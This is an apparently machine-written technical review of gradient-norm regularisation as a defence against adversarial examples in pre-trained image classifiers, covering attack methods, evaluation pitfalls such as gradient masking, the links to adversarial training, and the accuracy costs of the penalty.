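# Gradient-norm regularisation for adversarial robustness in pre-trained image classifiers

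## Adversarial examples, loss gradients and the ways of testing a defence

Gradient-norm regularisation adds a penalty to the usual training objective of a neural network that classifies images. The penalty grows with how steeply the network's error changes when the pixels change, so training favours networks whose output changes little when the image changes slightly. Researchers use the method as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets them wrong. The alteration need not be visible. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

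Training a large classifier can take weeks, so many people start from a pre-trained classifier, a network already trained for accuracy on ordinary images. Such networks have almost no resistance to adversarial examples. The practical questions are whether a gradient penalty can make an existing network more robust, and which tests would show that it had.

### The classifier, its loss and two kinds of gradient

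A classifier receives an image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). For each of its $K$ classes it computes a score, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. To measure how wrong the output is for an image whose true class is $y$, training normally uses the cross-entropy loss:

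$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The loss is about 0.11 when a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

The loss depends on both the image and the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so it can be differentiated with respect to either. Ordinary training holds the images fixed, computes the derivatives with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The loss gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, is the vector of derivatives with respect to the pixels, taken at one image and its true label with the weights fixed. It has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in a neural network, computes both kinds of derivative. An attacker uses the loss gradient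 to change the pixels in a direction that increases the loss.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the loss gradient out in terms of the logits, which in slightly rearranged form gives

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

The vectors $\nabla_x z_i$ are the rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, so the loss gradient is a weighted sum of those rows. The weights all shrink towards zero as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches one. A very confident network can therefore have a tiny loss gradient while its logits remain quite sensitive to the pixels. This is one source of gradient masking, where a network seems robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack.

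### The image benchmarks

Nearly all the experiments on gradient penalties use a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Pixels | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | 784 | 10 |
| Fashion MNIST | items of clothing | 28×28, grey | 784 | 784 | 10 |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 32×32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 | 10 |
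| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, finer categories | 32×32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 | 100 |
| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds | 224×224, colour | 50,176 | 150,528 | 1,000 |

ImageNet photographs vary in size, but Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, and many others feed them to their networks at 224×224. At that resolution, each input has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit. Researchers sometimes alter the other datasets too. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, convert SVHN to greyscale, which cuts the number of values in each input to a third.

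MNIST is also unusual in that its images are essentially binary, with each pixel standing for ink or no ink, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A fairly large change to a pixel's value therefore leaves the digit readable, and a classifier could in principle undo much of the change by rounding. Rounding would not work this way on photographs, which are full of mid-tones.

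### Norms and budgets

To call a change "small" one needs a measure of size. Write $\delta$ for the change, a list of $d$ numbers that the attacker adds to the image. Three norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, however many others change. The budget ε is the largest norm an attack may reach, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which norm is used. If an attacker shifts every number of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.016, an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 norm of about 2,361. None of these norms matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but most published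 results use one of them.

Digital images commonly store each number in 8 bits, which gives 256 grey levels (or levels of red, green and blue) with a step of 1/255 between them. The usual ℓ∞ budgets convert as follows:

- 0.3, the usual figure for MNIST, is 76.5 grey levels.
- 8/255, the usual figure for CIFAR-10, is 8 grey levels, or about 0.031.
- 4/255, the usual figure for ImageNet, is 4 grey levels, or about 0.016.

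The MNIST budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. A change of that size can raise a digit's black pixels to 0.3 and lower its white ones to 0.7, which leaves the digit faded but legible. On a photograph, it lets an attacker replace every value between 0.2 and 0.8 with the same grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square, so high accuracy at such a budget indicates a fault in the test. Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021) set the maximum distance to 0.3 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*, which makes their CIFAR-10 figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

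Very small perturbations are enough to make an undefended network misclassify images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a Swin Transformer, a type of image network, which labelled 84.19% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly (its clean accuracy). With an attack budget of one grey level, its robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, was zero.

### How the attacks find a perturbation

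The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues alters an image in one step. It keeps only the sign of each entry of the loss gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, giving $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. At a budget of 0.25, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, and it moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point near the original image.

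*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same name that has no perturbation budget. The attack approximates the classifier as linear near the current image, takes the shortest ℓ2 step to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were typically about five times smaller than those FGSM needed.

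The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) also searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a quantity that stays high until the classifier predicts a chosen wrong class, and it tries different weightings. Carlini and Wagner built versions that measure the change by its ℓ2 norm, its ℓ∞ norm or the number of altered pixels.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The others are FAB, which is also gradient-based, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy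 was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%.

FGSM and PGD perturb an image up to a given limit, whereas DeepFool and C&W stop close to the point where the label changes. A DeepFool image therefore lies just across the decision boundary of the network it was made to fool. A second network whose boundary is slightly different may well classify the image correctly, even without an effective defence.

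### Adversarial training

The main rival to gradient penalties, and the yardstick for them, is adversarial training: training on adversarial examples, normally generated afresh against the current network at each step. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

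where θ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples, regenerating the FGSM examples as the network changed, and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large budgets a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples worked better, and their MNIST network trained this way kept 89.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 against the strongest attack they tried. PGD training takes more computing time because every PGD step adds a forward and backward pass through the network for each batch of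 images.

### Transferred, white-box and adaptive attacks

How much we can conclude from a robust accuracy depends on what the attacker had access to. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the altered images on one model and tries them on another. This often succeeds because networks trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defended model itself, including its weights, and computes the altered images on it.

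Mądry and colleagues measured the gap on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8 grey levels, seven-step PGD computed on an ordinarily trained copy reduced accuracy only to 86.0%. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on a separate adversarially trained copy, and to 50.0% when computed on the network itself. Increasing the number of steps to 20 in this last case lowered accuracy to 45.8%. The choice of source model alone therefore changed accuracy by 36 percentage points, and the first test on its own would have made the network seem almost invulnerable.

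A transferred perturbation follows the loss gradient of the model it was made on. If training has turned the defended model's gradients in other directions, the perturbation acts on it more like random noise of the same size, which networks generally tolerate. Harmful directions may still exist, but the attacker has not looked for them on the defended model. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that networks trained with gradient penalties withstood adversarial examples made on other models but seemed vulnerable to examples made on themselves.

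A standard white-box attack can also fail against a network that is not robust. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, and high-confidence examples transferred from an undefended network also fooled them.

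Defences therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines these as attacks that the adversary constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the threat model, which states what an attacker may know and change. Even a defender's own adaptive test may not be enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had all attempted such a test, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This conclusion casts doubt on relying on AutoAttack, which is automated, though Croce and Hein claim only that it is a minimum test. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. AutoAttack probably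 gives a tighter bound for a network whose defence lies wholly in its training than for one with random or unusual components at test time, because the first has fewer special features for an adaptive attacker to exploit.

Simple checks reveal some faults in an evaluation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends several, including reporting clean accuracy and checking that a larger budget always helps the attacker, that accuracy falls to chance when the distortion is large, and that adaptive attacks beat all others. If a transferred attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, the white-box attack is not working properly.

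### Gradient penalties and how they reach a network

A gradient penalty needs no attack during training. In the form that Ross and Doshi-Velez use, the training objective for each image becomes

$$L + \lambda \, \|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$$

where the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. To minimise this, the optimiser must differentiate the loss gradient, itself a derivative with respect to pixels, once more with respect to the weights.

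Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the technique in 1992 as "double backpropagation", using a quadratic loss instead of cross-entropy, well before adversarial examples became a concern. Interest returned when it became clear that deep networks were vulnerable to such examples. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cited a smoothness penalty in training as an existing defence, and the paper that proposed defensive distillation mentioned double backpropagation as another candidate. In 2017 Ross and Doshi-Velez published tests of double backpropagation as a defence, which they believed to be the first analysis of how well it worked. Chris Finlay and co-authors later proposed a related penalty on the loss gradient and argued that it amounts to a single step of adversarial training. In 2021 Carbone and colleagues proposed the RP-Regularizer, which averages the penalty over random projections,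 meaning multiplications by random matrices that map a vector to fewer dimensions. The terminology is not quite settled. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) classify a method called deep defense as "gradient regularization", although its added term depends on an adversarial perturbation and not on the norm of the loss gradient.

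The penalty can be added at the start of training or later. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks from scratch with the penalty in the objective. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer that was already accurate on ImageNet, which means they continued its training, with the penalty added and all the weights free to change. Starting from a pre-trained model shortened a full run from 300 passes through the data to 100, or from roughly three weeks to one on eight graphics processors.

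Another approach leaves the pre-trained network frozen and adds parts around it. Carbone and colleagues do this in their RP-Ensemble, where new classifiers, each trained on randomly projected copies of the images, vote with the original network. They describe it as a fine-tuning technique, although the original weights do not change. The RP-Ensemble has no gradient penalty. Like the RP-Regularizer, it uses random projections, and Carbone and colleagues tested both methods on the same altered images.

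## Why the size of the loss gradient indicates vulnerability

The entries of the loss gradient, combined across all the pixels, give an estimate of how much an attack with a small budget can raise the loss. Write $g$ for the loss gradient of one image $x$, and $g_i$ for its entries. For a small change $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss by its tangent plane at $x$:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

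The attacker chooses $\delta$ to make the sum as large as the budget ε allows, and the best choice depends on the norm used to measure $\delta$.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value can change by up to ε independently, so the best attack moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of $g_i$, which is the FGSM step. Each pixel value then adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, for a total of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along the gradient and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Under an ℓ1 budget, the best attack changes only the pixel value with the steepest slope, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$.

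All three are cases of one rule. The dual norm of $g$, written $\|g\|_*$, is the largest value that $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ can take when $\delta$ has norm at most 1. Scaling this up to a budget of ε gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) states the rule for every ℓp norm, whose dual is the ℓq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the best $\delta$ explicitly from Hölder's inequality.

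An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose that every entry of its loss gradient is 0.01 in size. With a budget of 0.3, the estimates are as follows.

| Norm of the budget | Best change | Matching norm of the gradient | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | every pixel by 0.3 | ℓ1 norm: 7.84 | 2.35 |
| ℓ2 | every pixel by about 0.011 | ℓ2 norm: 0.28 | 0.084 |
| ℓ1 | one pixel by 0.3 | ℓ∞ norm: 0.01 | 0.003 |

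If the classifier gave the right digit a probability of 0.9 before the attack, a rise of 2.35 in the loss lowers that to about 0.09. With ten classes, a probability below 0.1 means some other digit scores higher, so the attack succeeds. A rise of 0.084 leaves the probability at 0.83. Most of this difference arises because a budget of 0.3 allows a far larger change in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 makes a change of ℓ2 length 8.4, and an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 8.4 would also raise the loss by 2.35.

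Random noise of the same size does much less damage. If each pixel moves by 0.3 up or down at random, the 784 contributions of 0.003 mostly cancel, and the loss typically rises or falls by about 0.084. The deliberate attack has 28 times the effect because all its contributions have the same sign.

### Which penalty matches which attack

A defence against ℓ∞ attacks should therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, and a defence against ℓ2 attacks should penalise the ℓ2 norm. The penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez is a squared ℓ2 norm, so it matches ℓ2 attacks, although researchers often test networks trained with it against ℓ∞ attacks.

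Penalising either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient also limits the other, because the ℓ1 norm of a vector with $d$ entries lies between its ℓ2 norm and $\sqrt{d}$ times its ℓ2 norm. This bound is loose when $d$ is large, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relation between the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several different ways. Penalising either norm lowered both, and the two penalties gave almost identical results once their strengths were put on a common scale.

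Why square the norm, when the derivation has no square in it? Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, obtain the square by replacing the hard budget with a price. The attacker may make a change of any size $r$ but pays $r^2/2a$ for it, where $a$ is a constant. The net gain $r\|g\|_* - r^2/2a$ is largest at $r = a\|g\|_*$, where it equals $\tfrac{a}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds $C$, and $a$ is below $1/C$, the true net gain is at most

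$$\frac{a}{2(1-aC)}\,\|g\|_*^2$$

The penalty can be used without knowing $a$ or $C$, because both are absorbed into the weight λ. Squaring the gradient norm gives images with large gradients more influence on training. An image whose gradient norm is ten times the average contributes a hundred times as much to the penalty as an image with the average norm.

### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

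The same approximation links gradient penalties to adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images. Putting the first-order estimate into that objective gives

$$\tfrac12\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big] \;\approx\; L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_*$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, averaging the loss on clean images with the loss under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size ε is equivalent to adding an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient with weight ε/2. The factor of one half comes from the averaging, so training on the attacked images alone would give a weight of ε. Double backpropagation corresponds in the same way to training on one-step ℓ2 attacks, except that it penalises the square of the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

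Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training convolutional networks with the same architecture, using either a gradient penalty (ℓ1 or ℓ2), one-step adversarial training (ℓ∞ or ℓ2) or seven-step PGD training, each at a range of strengths. Each penalty and its matching one-step attack produced nearly the same curves for accuracy and for the share of images whose classification an attack could change. A network's average gradient norm almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of the training method. Even PGD training gave no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than a gradient penalty did.

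This is strong evidence for the first-order argument, but only for very small attacks. The test budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels, roughly a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. A tangent plane is most accurate over short distances, so the experiment does not show whether the equivalence holds at the usual budget. One reason to doubt it is that Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large budgets gave no resistance to PGD, which would be very unlikely if the tangent plane were still a good approximation. FGSM training and gradient penalties are interchangeable only where that approximation holds, so the failure of FGSM training at large budgets does not show that gradient penalties fail there too.

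In the same experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images as training went on. A penalty acts only on training images, so a low norm there is weak evidence of robustness, and the norm needs to be measured on images the network has not seen.

### Attacks with several steps

The loss gradient measures the sensitivity of only one weighted combination of the network's logits. It is $g = J^\top u$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels and $u$ lists the weights on the logits. These weights depend on what the network predicts for the unaltered image. A multi-step attack recomputes them at each step and may find a combination of logits that changes to the pixels can shift further.

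Roth and colleagues therefore work with the operator norm of the Jacobian,

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q$$

The operator norm of the Jacobian $J$ of the logits with respect to the image is the largest change in the logits, measured in the $\ell_q$ norm, that an image perturbation of unit $\ell_p$ norm can cause if the network behaves linearly. When $p$ and $q$ are both 2, it is the largest singular value of $J$. A standard way to compute this value is the power method, which starts with a random direction $v$ in image space, multiplies it by $J$ to get a change in the logits, multiplies the result by $J^\top$ to return to image space, rescales, and repeats. The direction converges to the one to which the network is most sensitive. A step of PGD similarly uses a forward pass from pixels to logits and a backward pass from logits to pixels.

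Roth and colleagues prove that PGD training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm, computed by this kind of iteration, under four conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, as it is with the common ReLU activation, and every image within the budget lies in the same linear piece as the original.
- The step size tends to infinity, so each step lands on the edge of the budget and depends only on the latest gradient direction.
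- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the logits of the clean and the altered image, and does not use the cross-entropy loss.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are 1, 2 or ∞.

Ordinary adversarial training breaks most of these conditions because it uses finite steps and cross-entropy, and its perturbations cross from one linear piece to another. The equivalence still seems to hold approximately. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear throughout the perturbation budget used in training, much more so than normally trained ones. Networks trained with the operator-norm penalty were about as accurate under ten-step PGD as adversarially trained networks.

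From this, Roth and colleagues conclude that loss-gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training cannot protect sufficiently against iterative attacks, because a single backward pass does not in general find the most sensitive direction. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose penalised networks did as well against PGD as PGD-trained ones. Neither finding is conclusive. The main experiments of Roth and colleagues compare standard training, adversarial training and two kinds of spectral or operator-norm penalty. They include no network trained with a loss-gradient penalty, so the conclusion about such networks is inferred from the theory. The experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a tiny perturbation budget.

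With two classes, the objection does not apply, because only the difference between the two logits affects the label, and the loss gradient always points along the gradient of that difference. With a thousand classes, the weights in $u$ may be larger for a wrong class that is hard to reach than for one that is easy to reach. The operator norm has the opposite fault. It can make a network look more vulnerable than it is, because it counts changes that cannot alter the label, such as raising every logit by the same amount.

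### Curvature: steep slopes near a flat spot

A small gradient at an image does not rule out a large one a short distance away. For example, the loss could stay at 0.1 for the first 0.01 of a change in some direction, then rise with a slope of 100. The gradient at the image would be zero in that direction, but the loss would reach 2.1 at a distance of 0.03. ReLU networks can behave this way because they consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, and an attack that starts by following the gradient may never find the increase.

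To take account of this, Finlay and Oberman bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example using the gradient and a separate measure of curvature. They replace cross-entropy with a margin loss, $m(x) = \max_{i\ne y} p_i - p_y$, which is negative exactly when the classifier is right. Their curvature term is the furthest that this loss can rise above its tangent plane within a distance ε:

$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup_{x,\;\|v\|\le\varepsilon} \Big[\, m(x+v) - m(x) - \nabla m(x)\cdot v \,\Big]$$

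For every change $v$ within the budget, it follows that

$$m(x+v) \;\le\; m(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon)$$

If the right-hand side is negative, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. A cruder bound omits the curvature term. If $M$ is the largest gradient norm of $m$ over all images, an attacker must move the image by at least $-m(x)/M$ to change its label.

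If a classifier gives an image's true class a probability of 0.95 and its only rival 0.05, then $m = -0.9$. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with a strong squared ℓ2 penalty, had an average gradient norm of 0.35 and an estimated ω of 0.05 at an ℓ2 distance of 1. If the image had that average gradient norm, the bound at ε = 1 would be −0.9 + 0.35 + 0.05 = −0.5, and no attack of that size could work. For their undefended network, the estimated ω was already 1.80 at a distance of 0.5. This curvature term alone is twice the size of the margin, so the bound guarantees nothing even if the gradient at the image is zero.

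These are estimates, not certificates, because $M$ and ω are maxima over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute exactly except for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate them by sampling and statistical extrapolation, and report that the resulting bound fails on some test images.

An exact gradient penalty acts directly only on the slope at each training image. Finlay and Oberman instead approximate the squared norm by taking a short step of length $h$ along the normalised gradient direction $d$ and measuring how much the loss changes:

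$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

This reduces the computation needed to train large networks, and it also penalises a loss that bends upwards within the step. Their step was 0.01, yet curvature fell sharply at both distances where they measured it, 0.5 and 1. A gradient penalty in this form can evidently flatten the loss over a wider neighbourhood than the one it samples, though the derivation does not guarantee this.

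### Saturation: small gradients without robustness

A linear classifier with two classes shows exactly how confidence alone can make the loss gradient tiny. Let $w$ be its weights, and let the margin $z$ be its score for an image, counted as positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and the norm of the loss gradient is

$$\|g\|_2 = \frac{\|w\|_2}{1+e^{z}}$$

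An image with margin $z = 2$ has a gradient norm of about $0.12\|w\|_2$ and lies at a distance of $2/\|w\|_2$ from the decision boundary. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the margin to 20 and the weight norm tenfold, so the distance stays the same. Every image keeps its label, and every adversarial example still fools the classifier. But the gradient norm falls to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ times the original weight norm, a reduction by a factor of nearly six million.

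The first-order estimate is far too low in this case. Moving the image to the boundary raises the loss to $\log 2$, or 0.69, for both classifiers. Over that distance, the original classifier's loss rises by 0.57, while its tangent plane rises by 0.24. The rescaled classifier's loss rises by 0.69, while its tangent plane rises by about 0.00000004, so almost all of the rise comes from curvature. Saturation has made the loss extremely flat around the image and steep only towards the boundary.

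Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that rescaling a deep network's weights also leaves its decisions unchanged but alters the cross-entropy. Training could therefore enlarge the weights to reduce both the loss and the penalty on confidently classified images. In the linear example, a small increase in the weights lowers the gradient norm whenever $z$ exceeds about 1.28, which corresponds to a probability of 0.78 for the true class. On images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, larger weights increase the gradient norm. The incentive to enlarge the weights is therefore greatest for a network that already fits its training set with confidence, as pre-trained classifiers usually do.

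Gradient norms are still useful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed a close relation between gradient norm and vulnerability in networks of one design trained on one dataset. These networks presumably differed less in confidence than arbitrary networks do. Comparing the gradient norms of unrelated networks means little without also comparing their margins. Finlay and Oberman's bounds account for the margin automatically. Finlay and Oberman consider raising the temperature of the softmax, which divides all the logits by a constant. The slopes shrink, but the gap between the probabilities shrinks as well, and the guaranteed distance goes to zero.

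Penalising the Jacobian avoids part of the problem. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, show that, to first order, an ℓ∞ attack can raise the cross-entropy by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $J$. For ℓ2 attacks, they derive a similar bound from the sum of the squared entries. Neither sum shrinks as the network becomes confident. In the linear example, multiplying the weights by 10 makes the Jacobian ten times larger, so the penalty now counteracts the growth in confidence that comes from minimising the cross-entropy. However, these bounds can be much too pessimistic, and Wu and Li add an adjustable factor to weaken the penalty.

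### Why a penalty costs accuracy

To tell apart two similar images of different classes, a classifier has to change its output over a short distance, which requires a steep slope somewhere between them. A penalty discourages steep slopes, so the classifier tends to lose fine distinctions first. But a penalty applied only at the training images still allows sharp transitions in the space between classes. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier as having such transitions while staying nearly constant around the images of each class. The penalty reduces accuracy where images of different classes lie close together, or where the network cannot make its transitions sharp enough. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of accuracy in ordinary training came with considerably larger gradients.

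A result about kernel ridge regression makes the loss of flexibility precise. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies gradient penalties mainly as a defence against tampering with training data, but the argument about capacity is general. Kernel ridge regression predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to each of the $n$ training inputs. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between the training inputs, $y$ the list of their labels, and ρ the strength of the ordinary "ridge" penalty on complicated solutions. With a gradient penalty of strength κ, Granziol writes the weights α of the training inputs as the solution of

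$$(K + \rho I + \kappa G)\,\alpha = y$$

where $G$ is a matrix built from the gradients of the similarity function and has no negative eigenvalues. The effective degrees of freedom are

$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa) = \mathrm{tr}\big[K\,(K+\rho I+\kappa G)^{-1}\big]$$

This number measures how strongly the fitted values follow the labels. It equals $n$ if the model can reproduce any set of labels exactly, and it falls as penalties constrain the model. Suppose that, for some pattern in the labels, $K$ and $G$ both have the eigenvalue 1, and that ρ is 0.1. The model then fits 91% of the pattern without a gradient penalty, since 1/1.1 = 0.91, and 48% with a gradient penalty of κ = 1.

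Granziol states that the degrees of freedom strictly decrease as κ grows. We can check this by setting $A = K+\rho I+\kappa G$. The derivative of the degrees of freedom with respect to κ is then $-\mathrm{tr}(KA^{-1}GA^{-1})$, which is negative whenever $K$ is positive definite and $G$ is not zero. This decrease is uneven across patterns. For similarity functions that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the extra damping grows with the square of the frequency, so detail twice as fine receives four times the extra damping. In linear regression, the penalty lacks this selectivity and acts only as a stronger ridge penalty.

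The kernel result does not carry over to deep networks as a theorem. The matrix $G$ penalises the slope of the prediction, which is slightly different from penalising the slope of the loss, as is done for image classifiers. The proof in Granziol's appendix covers a related operation, widening the distance over which inputs count as similar, rather than the stated equation. Kernel regression also describes very wide networks whose internal features stay fixed during training, whereas practical networks learn their features.

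For any model, if training finds the exact minimum of the loss plus κ times a penalty, raising κ can never reduce the training loss. But this result covers only training images, and real training rarely reaches an exact minimum. A mild penalty may even improve accuracy on new images, which is why Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation.

Direct evidence from deep networks agrees with the kernel model. Granziol trained 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR images with penalties of different strengths, κ. After 90 passes through the data, clean accuracy was 80.85% at κ = 10,000 and 75.17% at κ = 100,000. After 450 passes, it was 84.19% and 79.05%. Longer training recovered nearly four points at the stronger penalty, but narrowed the gap between the two strengths only from 5.7 points to 5.1. About 2% of the training images had a planted mark and a false label, so the exact drop in accuracy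 on untampered data could differ.

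## Averaging the loss gradient over random projections

Carbone and colleagues proposed the RP-Regularizer in two versions, $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ and $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, which both add random projections to the squared ℓ2 penalty of double backpropagation. $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ projects each training image and computes the loss gradient at the projected image, whereas $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ computes the loss gradient at the original image and then projects the gradient. Algebraically, $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ is a noisy estimate of the ordinary penalty, while $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ is a different penalty that acts on heavily degraded images. This contradicts Carbone and colleagues' argument that the two versions become equivalent when the projections are large.

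### Directions off the data surface

Almost all possible lists of 784 pixel values look like static rather than MNIST digits. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, much as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The codimension is the difference between the two dimensions, which is one for the paper and probably several hundred for MNIST.

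Carbone and colleagues are motivated by Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's geometric analysis, which suggests that adversarial perturbations arise mainly in directions perpendicular to the data surface. This may be because the training images all lie on the surface, so training does little to constrain the network's output a short distance off it. A higher codimension gives an attacker more perpendicular directions to use. Carbone and colleagues infer that randomly chosen directions are likely to capture features that matter to an attacker.

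A rough calculation supports part of this inference. If the MNIST digits lay on a 15-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space, 769 dimensions would be perpendicular to it, and a random direction would have, on average, 98% of its squared length in those dimensions. But random directions are no more likely to point along one of the 769 than another, and the plain loss gradient already includes the slope along all of them. Targeting off-surface directions would require estimating where the surface lies, which neither version of the RP-Regularizer does. The geometric argument therefore supports penalising the gradient, but only weakly supports projecting it at random.

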